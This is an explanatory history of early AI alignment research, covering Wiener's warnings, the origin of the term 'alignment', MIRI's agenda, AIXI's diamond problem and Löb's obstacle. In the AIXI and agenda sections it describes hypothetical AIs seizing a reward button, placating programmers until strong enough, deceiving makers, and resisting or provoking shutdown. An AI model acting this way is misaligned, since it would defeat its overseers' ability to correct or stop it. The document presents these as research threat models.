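# How the AI alignment problem was first described, and how those descriptions shaped early research priorities

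## What the alignment problem is, and the names it was given

The alignment problem is how to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that pursue what their makers or users intend, especially when the systems are very capable. The founders of alignment research, working roughly between 2000 and 2019, disagreed about what made the problem hard. Some thought the basic theory of intelligent agents was missing. Others pointed to the difficulty of writing down what people want, to accidents in ordinary machine learning, or to the training methods laboratories already used. Each description suggested a different starting point for research.

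The problem is older than any of its names. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Unsalable stock bankrupts the owner because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. If, to use invented figures, the factory made 10,000 bottles a day and customers bought 6,000, about 720,000 unsold bottles would pile up in those six months. The factory runs exactly as programmed, but the owner wanted to make money and had programmed it only to make bottles.

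In this literature, a system's *goal* is the result its choices serve to bring about; the word doesn't imply feelings or awareness. A goal is usually written as a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number, which an agent then tries to make as high as possible. The factory's rule gives 10,000 to a day at full speed and 6,000 to a day that matches demand, so the machine chooses full speed. The owner ranks full speed last, but nobody put his ranking into the machine.

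*Reinforcement learning* leads to the same problem by trial and error. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a system that is given a reward function and a discount factor by its designer. It learns a policy, or way of choosing actions, that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. If r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards on successive days and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, the sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. If the factory earns one point per bottle, running at full speed gives the larger sum whatever γ is, because it earns more points every day. A better learning algorithm would only find this ruinous policy sooner. If the owner rewarded bottles sold instead, the machine might score well by selling below cost.

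A human owner can at least close the plant once he notices. That remedy looks weaker against a *superintelligence*, a system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In their history of the field, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition but left open how anyone would build such a system.

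### Warnings before there was a field

Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think is mostly a defence of the idea that they could. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would do well in the conversational test now named after him. He estimated that writing the program by hand would take sixty workers fifty years, which seemed slow to him, so he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. He had tried this on a small scale and did not consider the experiment a success. He also observed that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was happening inside it. He thought that people who found the prospect of thinking machines too dreadful to contemplate needed consolation more than refutation.

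A year later Turing's tone was more serious. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes his 1951 view that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Turing also discussed the prospect in a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, *Can digital computers think?*, calling it "remote" but "not astronomically remote" (quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*). In these passages he was concerned with the machines' power and did not trace the danger to a badly chosen goal.

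Wiener, who had made his name with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, based his article on a lecture he gave to American scientists in December 1959. He described a checkers program that, after ten to twenty hours of practice, could beat the man who had programmed it, using tactics he had not foreseen. Wiener concluded that people already lacked completely effective control over such machines. He warned that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it is doing, so human criticism can arrive too late to matter. He also imagined a learning machine that trains on war games and then directs a real war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. Since people would have no chance to correct a mistaken purpose partway through, Wiener argued,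 they had better be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Writers have long quoted that sentence. Russell, in an essay for OpenMind, wrote that the most likely source of trouble was objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own", and then quoted Wiener's statement of the problem. Wiener offered no method for getting the purpose right. He asked that people's understanding of their machines keep pace with the machines' performance, and that scientists use their imaginations before they used their new powers. He also doubted that this could be fully achieved. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

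The third early warning came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

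The condition takes up half a sentence. Good's paper makes many suggestions for research, and those in its abstract concern how to build the machine: how a brain might physically store meaning and memory, and what a machine would need to do the same. Turing's child machine was a similar research proposal. Two of these three men therefore had research programmes for making intelligent machines, but none of the three proposed one for keeping such machines to their makers' purposes. The rest of the century brought more warnings but, according to Burden and colleagues, little beyond speculation. *Timeline of AI safety* has an entry for 1979, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin discussed how hard it would be to bring such machines' goals into line with people's, and another for 1993, when the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge revived Good's idea of an intelligence explosion for a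 wider public.

People began to set up organisations in 2000. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) on 27 July of that year. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, although Burden and colleagues date the change to 2012. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, followed in 2014. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory backed by Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In 2016 Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at the University of California, Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the field's largest early philanthropic funder, made risks from AI a focus area. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, also had a safety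 team in the second half of the 2010s.

### From Friendly AI to alignment

SIAI's first official mission, in force until 2006, was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". *Friendly AI* was Yudkowsky's term, which he explained at length in a June 2001 text. It meant an AI that acts, on the whole, for the benefit of humanity, and the term also covered the research needed to design one. The institute later gave up its aim of creating advanced AI and turned to the risks, though Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when.

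A reader of the linguistics blog Language Log attributed the later change of vocabulary to confusion over the word "friendly", which Yudkowsky used for a technical property of a goal system but people took as a description of manners. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* (2025) reproduces the reader's comment. It is only one outsider's memory, but it fits the way MIRI's writers replaced the name.

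*Control problem* was the most obvious alternative. Good had already written of keeping the machine under control, and Bostrom used the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *AI alignment* (2015), an encyclopaedia entry that he revised until 2017, Yudkowsky complained that the phrase can sound adversarial. He compared the AI to a rocket that its builders have to point somewhere, and said "control" suggests that it already points the wrong way and must be forced round. Paul Christiano, who would later lead alignment research at OpenAI, did not share the objection, at least at first. In 2016 he still preferred "AI control" for the task of making sure that AI systems do not competently pursue the wrong thing, and he kept a blog under that title. By 2018 the blog was called *AI Alignment*.

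Most of the evidence for where the term "alignment" came from dates from a few weeks in late 2014. Drafts of MIRI's technical research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October, but by 20 November they used "aligned AI". Between those dates, on 14 November, the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that the algorithms were useful and that the harm came from the quasi-religious story people told about them. Edge invited replies, and Russell wrote that the worry was that a machine good at making decisions would serve a utility function that "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", not that machines would become conscious. He called this the value alignment problem and wanted the whole field to work on it. FHI quoted his reply on its own website as a description of FHI's position.

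Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, has recalled that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. By his account, then, MIRI did not copy it from Edge. Yudkowsky also credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem". However, someone who hosted Russell at a public event reported asking him directly whether he coined the name, and Russell said he had not.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Bensinger recalls only that Russell proposed the word, not that he invented it. Shapiro and Shachter had already used "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, though hardly anyone cited it and nobody has shown that Russell took the phrase from it. MIRI's writers had also used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before the switch. The word was used in other fields too. The Language Log post traces a very close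 parallel to the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt, who wrote in 1976 about alignment between what people do and what their culture expects of them, but the post offers no evidence that anyone in AI had read them.

None of this evidence is strong. Bensinger and Yudkowsky are colleagues, so their memories are not independent, and Russell's denial is second-hand. Russell probably brought the word to MIRI, but it is doubtful that he invented it, and nobody may have deliberately coined it.

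MIRI's own decision to drop "value" was more consequential. Bensinger gives two reasons for it. MIRI saw value learning, the task of getting a machine to find out what people care about, as only one part of the problem, and its staff did not want readers to mistake it for the whole. The phrase "value alignment" also suggests two parties, each with values, who need to be brought into agreement, but in ordinary speech values belong to people, and "goals" or "preferences" is more neutral for a machine. Yudkowsky made the same distinction, using "value alignment" for the main subproblem and "AI alignment" for the whole problem of developing advanced machine intelligence that produces good outcomes when people run it.

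In another contribution to Edge, Russell called research on value alignment "well worth pursuing" and named a possible method: a household robot could learn something about what its owner wants by watching the owner make coffee in the morning. MIRI's version of the problem was broad enough to include questions that such observation would not solve, such as how to keep a goal stable in a machine that rewrites itself.

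The term "alignment" then spread, although Russell, its supposed author, came to prefer "provably beneficial AI" and, by the time of his 2019 book, "the problem of control". A widely read newsletter adopted "alignment" in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened that July. The term's meaning also loosened. Burden and colleagues count a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular person, institution or group. A machine that faithfully carried out a murderer's wishes would meet that definition but not Yudkowsky's, which requires good outcomes.

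### AI safety, and who would say it in public

The field adopted the name *AI safety* around 2015 to look respectable, according to some people who were already working on extinction risk. "Safety" could cover both preventing self-driving cars from crashing and preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone, so a machine-learning researcher could work on the first without having to defend concern about the second. These insiders usually cite the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example. This is their interpretation of other people's motives, and some researchers may simply have called the subject safety because they believed accidents in ordinary systems and disasters in advanced ones were the same kind of thing.

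If the broader name, "AI safety", was meant to win acceptance, it partly worked. It drew in people who did not think of themselves as working on extinction, but it predictably became less specific, and those who did work on extinction began to say "AI existential safety" to be understood. In 2021 "alignment" was the narrower term and more closely tied to catastrophe. Within a few years the connotations had reversed, and a researcher could say that he did alignment and none of "that crazy safety stuff".

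Yudkowsky objected to "safety" because of how the name divides the work, not because of respectability. He pointed out that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", since building a bridge includes making sure it doesn't fall down. Setting safety apart implies that one group can build the advanced AI and another can make it behave afterwards, and he thought the problem did not divide that way. But a subject that does divide that way is much easier to join, because a laboratory can hire a safety team, and a funder can pay for a safety project, without anyone having to reconsider how to build AI.

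So the disputes over names were partly disputes over what work to do. Making a Friendly AI meant designing an agent from the beginning, while work on AI safety could start with whatever systems laboratories were already running. It is less clear how much these descriptions guided researchers and funders, who may sometimes have chosen the work for other reasons and found the words later.

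## The view that the basic theory was missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares thought that nobody yet understood intelligence well enough to build a safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky had co-founded SIAI, Muehlhauser ran it in the early 2010s, and Soares took over from him in June 2015. They feared that someone would build a powerful AI without a finished theory, using methods that worked for reasons the builder didn't understand.

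### From building an AI to warning about one

SIAI originally intended to build the AI itself, and Friendliness was at first one part of that plan. Yudkowsky interrupted work on a long design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", to write what was meant to be a small companion paper on how to make such a system benevolent. In an email of 18 April, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) reported that the paper had taken eight months and was more than twice as long as the rest of the design.

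In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any safety measure that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. He argued that such measures might work well for a while but would fail completely as the system improved. He also assumed, to be cautious, that people could not restrain the AI by force. Safety therefore depended entirely on what the system was trying to do.

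Yudkowsky was hopeful about that part. He imagined a sceptic describing an AI that is told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the solar system into computers to do it. He replied that everyone in the audience can tell this is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood whatever lets people make that judgement might need no compromises in its design. MIRI later thought he had reached this conclusion too quickly. In the institute's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) pointed out that a system may work out exactly what its makers intended and still have no motive to do it.

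Yudkowsky once reasoned that a superintelligence would discover whatever moral truths existed, so building one quickly was the right thing to do. He dates his change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and seeing how dangerous they had been. He also concluded that a person can take the best available action and still die as a result.

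The organisation's change is harder to date. MIRI's own history puts the move to alignment research between 2000 and 2003. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an encyclopaedia article, gives 2005 and describes SIAI's original purpose as speeding up the development of AI. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, SIAI's tax returns through 2006 stated the old mission of creating a Friendly AI, and those from 2007 on stated a different one. The tax returns are the only evidence here from the time, but an organisation can easily leave an old mission statement on its forms for years. Most likely Yudkowsky changed his mind first and SIAI updated its tax returns several years later.

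By 2008 Yudkowsky was mainly warning that people overestimate how well they understand AI. *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) opened with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". He thought that people who know nothing about the insides of stars usually realise it, but readily believe that they understand intelligence.

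The chapter also gives an example of what a real understanding would provide. In it, people invent computers before telescopes and build a general AI while still believing that the Sun goes round the Earth. If the programmers understood how to learn from evidence, the AI could correct their mistake by discovering the orbits of the planets for itself. The programmers would need the mathematics of probability but not Newton's. Yudkowsky wanted a theory of that kind for goals as well as beliefs.

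### What a computer the size of Jupiter could not do

Soares set out the argument most clearly in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), a post for the institute's summer fundraiser. He made no strong claim about when superintelligence would arrive or what kind of software it would be, so he needed a way to find problems that would matter regardless. He proposed asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had enormous computing power and a very simple goal.

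The first step of the argument is that trial and error is not enough. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the winning designs did not use the capacitors that a human engineer would have used. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If Bird and Layzell had tested their designs on a simulated board containing only the features they thought relevant, they would never have noticed this possibility. Soares accepted that testing is essential, but argued that a more powerful search finds more solutions of this kind, and that with a superintelligence the first failure outside the laboratory could be catastrophic. He concluded that its designers would also need to understand why the search should produce only acceptable results.

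Next he divided the open problems of AI into those people can solve in principle but not yet in practice, and those they couldn't solve even by *brute force*, that is, by trying every possibility on an unlimited computer. He put computer vision in the first class. His example was an indestructible box that displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. People already know how to write a program that would become extremely good at answering if there were no limit on how long it could run.

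That program would be a limited version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing its observations. It discards the programs whose output contradicts what it has seen so far and weights the others by simplicity, so that a program q with a length of ℓ(q) bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). It then scores each plan by adding up, over all the remaining programs, the weight of the program times the total reward R that the program predicts:

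value(plan) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, plan)

Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1. If plan A would earn 5 points according to the shorter program and 10 according to the longer one, its value is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. If plan B would earn 7 and 0, its value is 5.6, so AIXI follows plan A. AIXI never examines how either program arrives at its numbers.

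This is why the box has to be indestructible. If the machine can open the box, the highest-scoring plan is probably to rewire it to give full marks forever.

Soares imagined giving the unlimited computer a goal in the world. The machine would be the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, and its task would be to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond has an exact definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the example avoids questions about what people value. In outline, the machine has to model the world, predict the results of each plan, and choose the one that produces the most diamond.

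AIXI's method fails at the last step because the environment doesn't provide a score. Suppose again that two programs fit everything the machine's cameras have recorded. In one, a warehouse holds a thousand tonnes of diamond, while in the other, the warehouse is empty and a picture of diamonds has been placed in front of the lens. Both programs produce the same camera images, so the machine has to examine the programs themselves to count the carbon atoms. But the brute-force search produces arbitrary programs, and nobody knows how to identify a carbon atom in them.

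Even if someone solved this for one theory of physics, the solution might fail when the machine adopted another. The machine could begin with a model made of atoms and later replace it with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons, or of quantum fields. A routine that searches for objects labelled "carbon" would then find nothing. Soares and Fallenstein use the term *ontology identification* for the problem of finding the things a goal refers to inside a model that describes the world in other terms. People seem to manage it by starting at a middle level, with rocks and other people, and adding deeper levels as they learn. Soares knew of no algorithm that does the same.

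A supervisor could restore the score by pressing a reward button whenever the machine does something useful for making diamonds, but the machine would then have a reason to seize the button. Soares and Fallenstein thought that punishing it for trying would only teach it to placate its programmers until it was strong enough to take it.

Soares concluded that faster computers would not supply the missing theory, because people don't yet understand a problem if they couldn't solve it even with unlimited computing power. He wanted to work on such problems first.

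Readers of the post questioned the premise about computing power. Jacob Cannell argued that unlimited power could make the problem harder to think about, because people may then try to predict the distant future in full detail and define a goal over all of it. Children, he noted, begin with a small model of the world and simple wants, and extend both together. Soares replied that a programmer with too much computing power can leave the excess unused.

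Another commenter had a better objection. AIXI can use a single complete model at the lowest level, so the diamond problem looks like a crisis that comes when that model changes. A machine with limited resources would switch between several models, coarse and fine, and its makers would have to keep "carbon atom" in the coarse model tied to the right things in the fine one. The commenter said that anyone building a general AI would need to do that anyway, and that experiments in machine learning were the natural way to find out how. The commenter therefore agreed with Soares that the problem is real, but not that it needs a separate institute.

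In his reply to Cannell, Soares imagined meeting a programmer from the future who knows how to build a general AI, and asking how the machine forms its picture of the world. He strongly expected a clear, step-by-step explanation of the algorithm. He asked whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to say that "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

### Chess, probability and whether theory comes first

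Soares supported his conclusion with two historical comparisons, the first from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but part of his reasoning was that no machine could play chess. He said that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from the position. Claude Shannon answered him in 1950 by describing a program for perfect play, which lists every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and then works backwards from the results.

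Nobody can run Shannon's program. If each side always has thirty legal moves, looking just two moves ahead for each side already means 810,000 lines of play. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion, came forty-six years after Shannon's paper and still needed shortcuts, but it used them to search Shannon's tree of moves. Soares thought that someone who knew only what Poe knew could not even have started.

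His second comparison is to probability theory. For centuries, people who tried to reason exactly about chance ran into paradoxes, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject firm foundations. The theory lets a programmer see, for instance, that a system which gives some possibility a starting probability of zero can never learn that it is true, because updating on evidence multiplies that zero by a factor. Without the theory, a programmer might run into this failure repeatedly and never know why.

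Both comparisons show that a theory can be useful to people who never carry out its ideal procedure, but they are weaker evidence that the theory has to come first. The goal of chess was already defined, since everyone agreed what checkmate was, while the machine's difficulty with diamonds is largely in connecting the goal to the world. Soares conceded that researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without probability theory, and Soares and Fallenstein admit that application has often come before theory. The examples are also all successes, and Soares doesn't count the failed attempts to found a science. History is therefore not enough to support the conclusion without the premise that people may get no second try with a superintelligence.

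Soares and Cannell also disagreed about the historical evidence. Soares pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Their builders could have argued that only messy methods would work in a messy world, and Judea Pearl's theory of probabilistic networks would have proved them wrong. Cannell answered that Pearl's methods quickly replaced the rules in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. In vision, speech and robotics, hand-written systems survived for decades, and any that were replaced gave way to neural networks, whose complexity nobody designs by hand.

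A further difficulty is that good theory also helps people who are not worried about safety. Soares supported his case by citing the founders of DeepMind, who counted Shane Legg's thesis, a theoretical account of reinforcement learning, among the signs that it was time to start building general AI. If so, a theory of how to make diamonds might also bring dangerous systems closer. When a reader raised this worry in a public question session in June 2015, Soares agreed that understanding how to reason under uncertainty would probably shorten the time to advanced AI. He said he would rather have ten years and a system built on solid foundations than twenty years that produced "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches bolted on at the end". That trade makes sense only to someone about as pessimistic as Soares, who thought almost every default path led to disaster, so speeding things up would mostly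 bring forward losses that were coming anyway.

### The agenda of 2014

Soares and Benya Fallenstein turned this argument into a list of problems in their research agenda. They chose problems that mathematicians could make progress on immediately, that few people were studying, and that would help with alignment in particular. Each problem also had to be one that people could not safely hand over to an AI. For example, it would be unwise to ask a system that might be deceiving its makers to work out how to prevent such deception.

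Because of these filters, the agenda doesn't rank problems by importance alone. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification, the use of proofs to check software, "absolutely crucial" for very reliable programs, but left it out because plenty of people were already working on it. They called learning what people value vital, but gave most of their space to *highly reliable agent design*, which they said offered the most questions that researchers could start on. They acknowledged that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded to some critics like general AI research. They replied that someone could probably build a superintelligence without solving these problems, but probably couldn't align it.

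Their first topic, *realistic world-models*, includes the search for carbon atoms and a second fault in AIXI, which is that AIXI is separate from its environment and exchanges only observations and actions with it. A real computer is part of the world it models, made of the same sort of matter and easy to damage. Its hypotheses should therefore be limited to worlds that contain the computer. Nobody had defined that set of worlds or said what makes one simpler than another.

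*Decision theory* is the study of what makes an action the best one available. The usual method is to work out what would happen after each possible action and pick the one with the best result. But a computer program with a fixed input will in fact do only one thing, so the method needs a way to work out what would have happened if it had done another. Soares and Fallenstein use a game in which a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In ordinary causal reasoning, the copy's move is held fixed, so defecting always scores higher: 5 rather than 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if it defects. But the copy will make the same move, so the only possible scores are 3 and 1, and cooperating is better. Nobody had a general rule for harder cases, where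 the opponent runs the same method in another programming language or makes the same move only 98 per cent of the time.

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. If a ball is dropped into a box of ramps and levers with two exits, someone who knows every detail of the mechanism may still be unable to say where the ball will come out, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory does not account for this, since it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of a hypothesis. Hutter and others had proposed a way of assigning starting probabilities to mathematical statements, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer could even approximate it.

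The agenda's other topics concern mistakes by the designers. *Error tolerance* means building a system that lets people correct it, and the standard toy problem is an off switch. If finishing a task is worth 10 to the system and shutdown is worth 0, the system does best by keeping people away from the switch. If shutdown is worth 20, it does best by provoking them to press it. Making the system indifferent to shutdown doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Burden and colleagues explain, such a system has a reason to gamble and then force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly. Soares and Fallenstein wanted designs that never acquire a motive to deceive people, because penalties for deception would only reward a system for finding deceptions that the penalty's definition misses.

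The last topic is *value specification*. Human wishes are too complicated to write out, so the machine would have to learn them from examples, and examples leave gaps. If the training data consists of happy people labelled "good" and suffering people labelled "bad", the simplest rule that fits might favour mechanical dolls with smiling faces. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that notices such a gap and asks about it.

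### Why a proof does not carry over to a successor

The remaining topic is how a system can reason about a successor more intelligent than itself. Soares and Fallenstein named it *Vingean reflection*, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict the behaviour of something smarter than oneself. A parent system can't check in advance what its successor will do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. So the parent needs a general argument that whatever the successor does will be safe.

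Take a system that acts only when it can prove, in a formal proof system T, that the action is safe. It is about to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. "Trusting" the successor here means proving in T that its actions will be safe. The natural argument runs as follows:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
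3. So whatever the successor does is safe.

Step 2 looks trivial, but T cannot supply it in general. The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any proof system strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic. Write Prov(P) for "T proves the statement P". Löb's theorem is:

if T proves "Prov(P) → P", then T proves P.

In other words, T can prove that its own proof of P would be reliable only when it can already prove P.

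The reason is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "Prov(P) → P". Add to T the assumption that P is false, and call the result T*. Since T* contains both "Prov(P) → P" and "not P", it proves that T does not prove P. This is equivalent to saying that T* is consistent, because a contradiction derived from "not P" would give a proof of P in T. So T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T* must then be inconsistent, so T proves P.

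If P is "opening valve 7 is safe", the parent can establish step 2 only if it can already prove P without relying on the successor. But the successor was supposed to handle the cases that the parent hasn't worked out. The parent's designers also can't add step 2 to T as a rule for every statement, because T would then prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. A system that proves 0 = 1 can prove anything, including that a lethal action is safe.

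The parent can avoid this problem by using a stronger proof system, made of T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses plain T. But that successor has a weaker proof system than its parent, and its own successor would need a weaker one still. An AI that starts with ten such assumptions can rebuild itself only ten times, so its ability to approve successors shrinks as it becomes more intelligent.

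Löb's theorem is proven, but its relevance to AI was a guess. The obstacle it poses applies to systems that require proof, and Soares and Fallenstein accepted that a practical system would mostly deal in probabilities. But they said that similar obstacles had turned up in early attempts to combine logic with probability. They also thought that a machine might need something close to proof before rewriting itself, as engineers do for autopilot software. By 2014 they and their colleagues had partial solutions in simplified models, but they had not shown that any machine people were likely to build would face the obstacle.

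### Mathematics full time

MIRI had not done this kind of work for most of its history. According to MIRI's account, Yudkowsky spent the years after 2006 largely writing essays about reasoning and building a community of readers, while the institute ran an annual conference on future technologies. In 2013 MIRI announced that it would do less outreach and more research.

Yudkowsky explained the plan that year in a strategy conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, all of whom doubted it. In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) published the following January, he says that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he didn't expect this to change. He therefore thought MIRI should find people who could map the theoretical problems, raise the money to pay them, and hold workshops. He had little hope of handing a careless AI project results thirty years later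 that would make its machine safe. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the start, because he knew of no technique for making an arbitrary powerful system Friendly.

Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would do the technical work, but said his reasons for the change were largely different. He thought that only people trying to design a Friendly AI could answer some strategic questions, such as how much harder it is to build one than to build any AI at all. Technical problems attracted the cleverest people more easily than strategy did, and he wanted those people thinking about strategy too, so he was recruiting workshop participants to read a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Universities also took technical papers more seriously, and other organisations had taken over MIRI's former work on strategy, community building and training in rationality. Several of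 these reasons would have held even if none of MIRI's theorems were ever used in an AI, so belief in the missing theory doesn't fully explain the turn to mathematics.

The change affected hiring at MIRI, which selected researchers for skill in mathematics and computer science and gave little weight to forecasting ability or political sense. Jessica Taylor, who joined in August 2015, described the ideal recruit as someone who can take part of a difficult philosophical problem and turn it into mathematics. The research team had only three members in the summer of 2015, when Soares was planning four or five more workshops to find others. He hoped for a "fully naturalized AIXI" within the next five years, meaning a solid account of how to build a Friendly AI by brute force. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody outside MIRI was working towards a theory of highly reliable advanced agents.

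Soares didn't think the mathematics was the whole problem. When asked in the same session which part of reducing the risk was most neglected, he named policy and international coordination. He said that knowing how to build an aligned AI does not ensure that anyone builds one, and that an international arms race would make that a lot harder to ensure.

### Machine learning enters the programme

In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues. It listed eight research topics for systems that work much like existing machine learning systems but are far more capable. All eight concerned value specification, error tolerance or both. It left out highly reliable agent design, the largest part of the earlier agenda, and described it as a separate programme.

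One of the topics begins with an old story about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so it had learned to detect brightness. Taylor and colleagues call the story a parable, and it doesn't matter much whether it happened. They wanted a method that would detect that the training examples included no American tanks in sunshine, and would have a person label one. Soares and Fallenstein had worried about the same gap in the examples, but here it appeared in a system that a student could train. Other topics included limiting a system's side effects and getting it to stop once a goal is well enough achieved.

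In October, a reader at MIRI's public question session remarked that the institute's strategy had changed dramatically (MIRI, 2016). Soares disagreed. He said that his priorities were largely the same as the year before, and that the institute was splitting its research time between the two agendas because new researchers had arrived with views of their own. He also counted a recent result on logical uncertainty as serious progress on the old problems.

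Another reader asked why MIRI was moving into machine learning, if it meant to work only on problems that others would neglect. Taylor replied that the particular topics were still neglected. She added that if advanced AI came soon, less safety research of any kind would have been done by then, so work aimed at that possibility was more valuable. She also said she would find it hard to think about alignment at all without thinking about how to train a learning system with feedback.

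The new work kept some of the old method. Taylor said that MIRI researchers still asked how they would reach a given result if they had some ability that nobody yet had. That ability could be unlimited computing power, as in Soares's example, or now "extremely powerful machine learning systems". The standard of safety was also far from ordinary engineering practice. Taylor and colleagues had in mind guarantees such as the system making no significant mistakes after a certain period.

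Soares was therefore partly right that little had changed, but some of his researchers were now starting from the kind of system that other laboratories were building. During the same question session, he gave an example of a disagreement that seemed important to him, one with Paul Christiano over how hard it would be to align an AI without a correct theory of how it carries out its abstract reasoning. Both thought this disagreement was a main reason they worked on different things.

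## The view that the hard part is specifying the right goal

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell all thought that a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal could do enormous harm while working exactly as its builders designed it. Russell concluded from this that AI researchers had defined their subject badly and should redefine it. Yudkowsky also believed that the theory of agents was missing.

Russell also gave a short explanation of why a small error in the objective can matter so much. In *Of myths and moonshine*, his reply to Lanier, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Suppose a factory spends 50 units of its budget on production and 50 on cleaning its waste water, and the machine that divides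 the budget has an objective that counts only production. If the machine can shift just 5 units, cleaning still gets 45 and the owner may not notice, but if it can shift all 50, cleaning gets nothing. The same error in the objective does more damage when the machine has more power to pursue it.

Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* adds the story of Tithonus, who received immortality but not youth. It treats such stories as warnings against thinking we can control the world just by describing what we want.

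### The Outcome Pump

In 2007 Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine. The user specifies a result, and the device keeps resetting time until that result happens. The user can also make a reset more likely after some results than after others. If the chance of a reset is 99 per cent when a coin lands heads and 1 per cent when it lands tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads, although the device has no model of coins or of its user.

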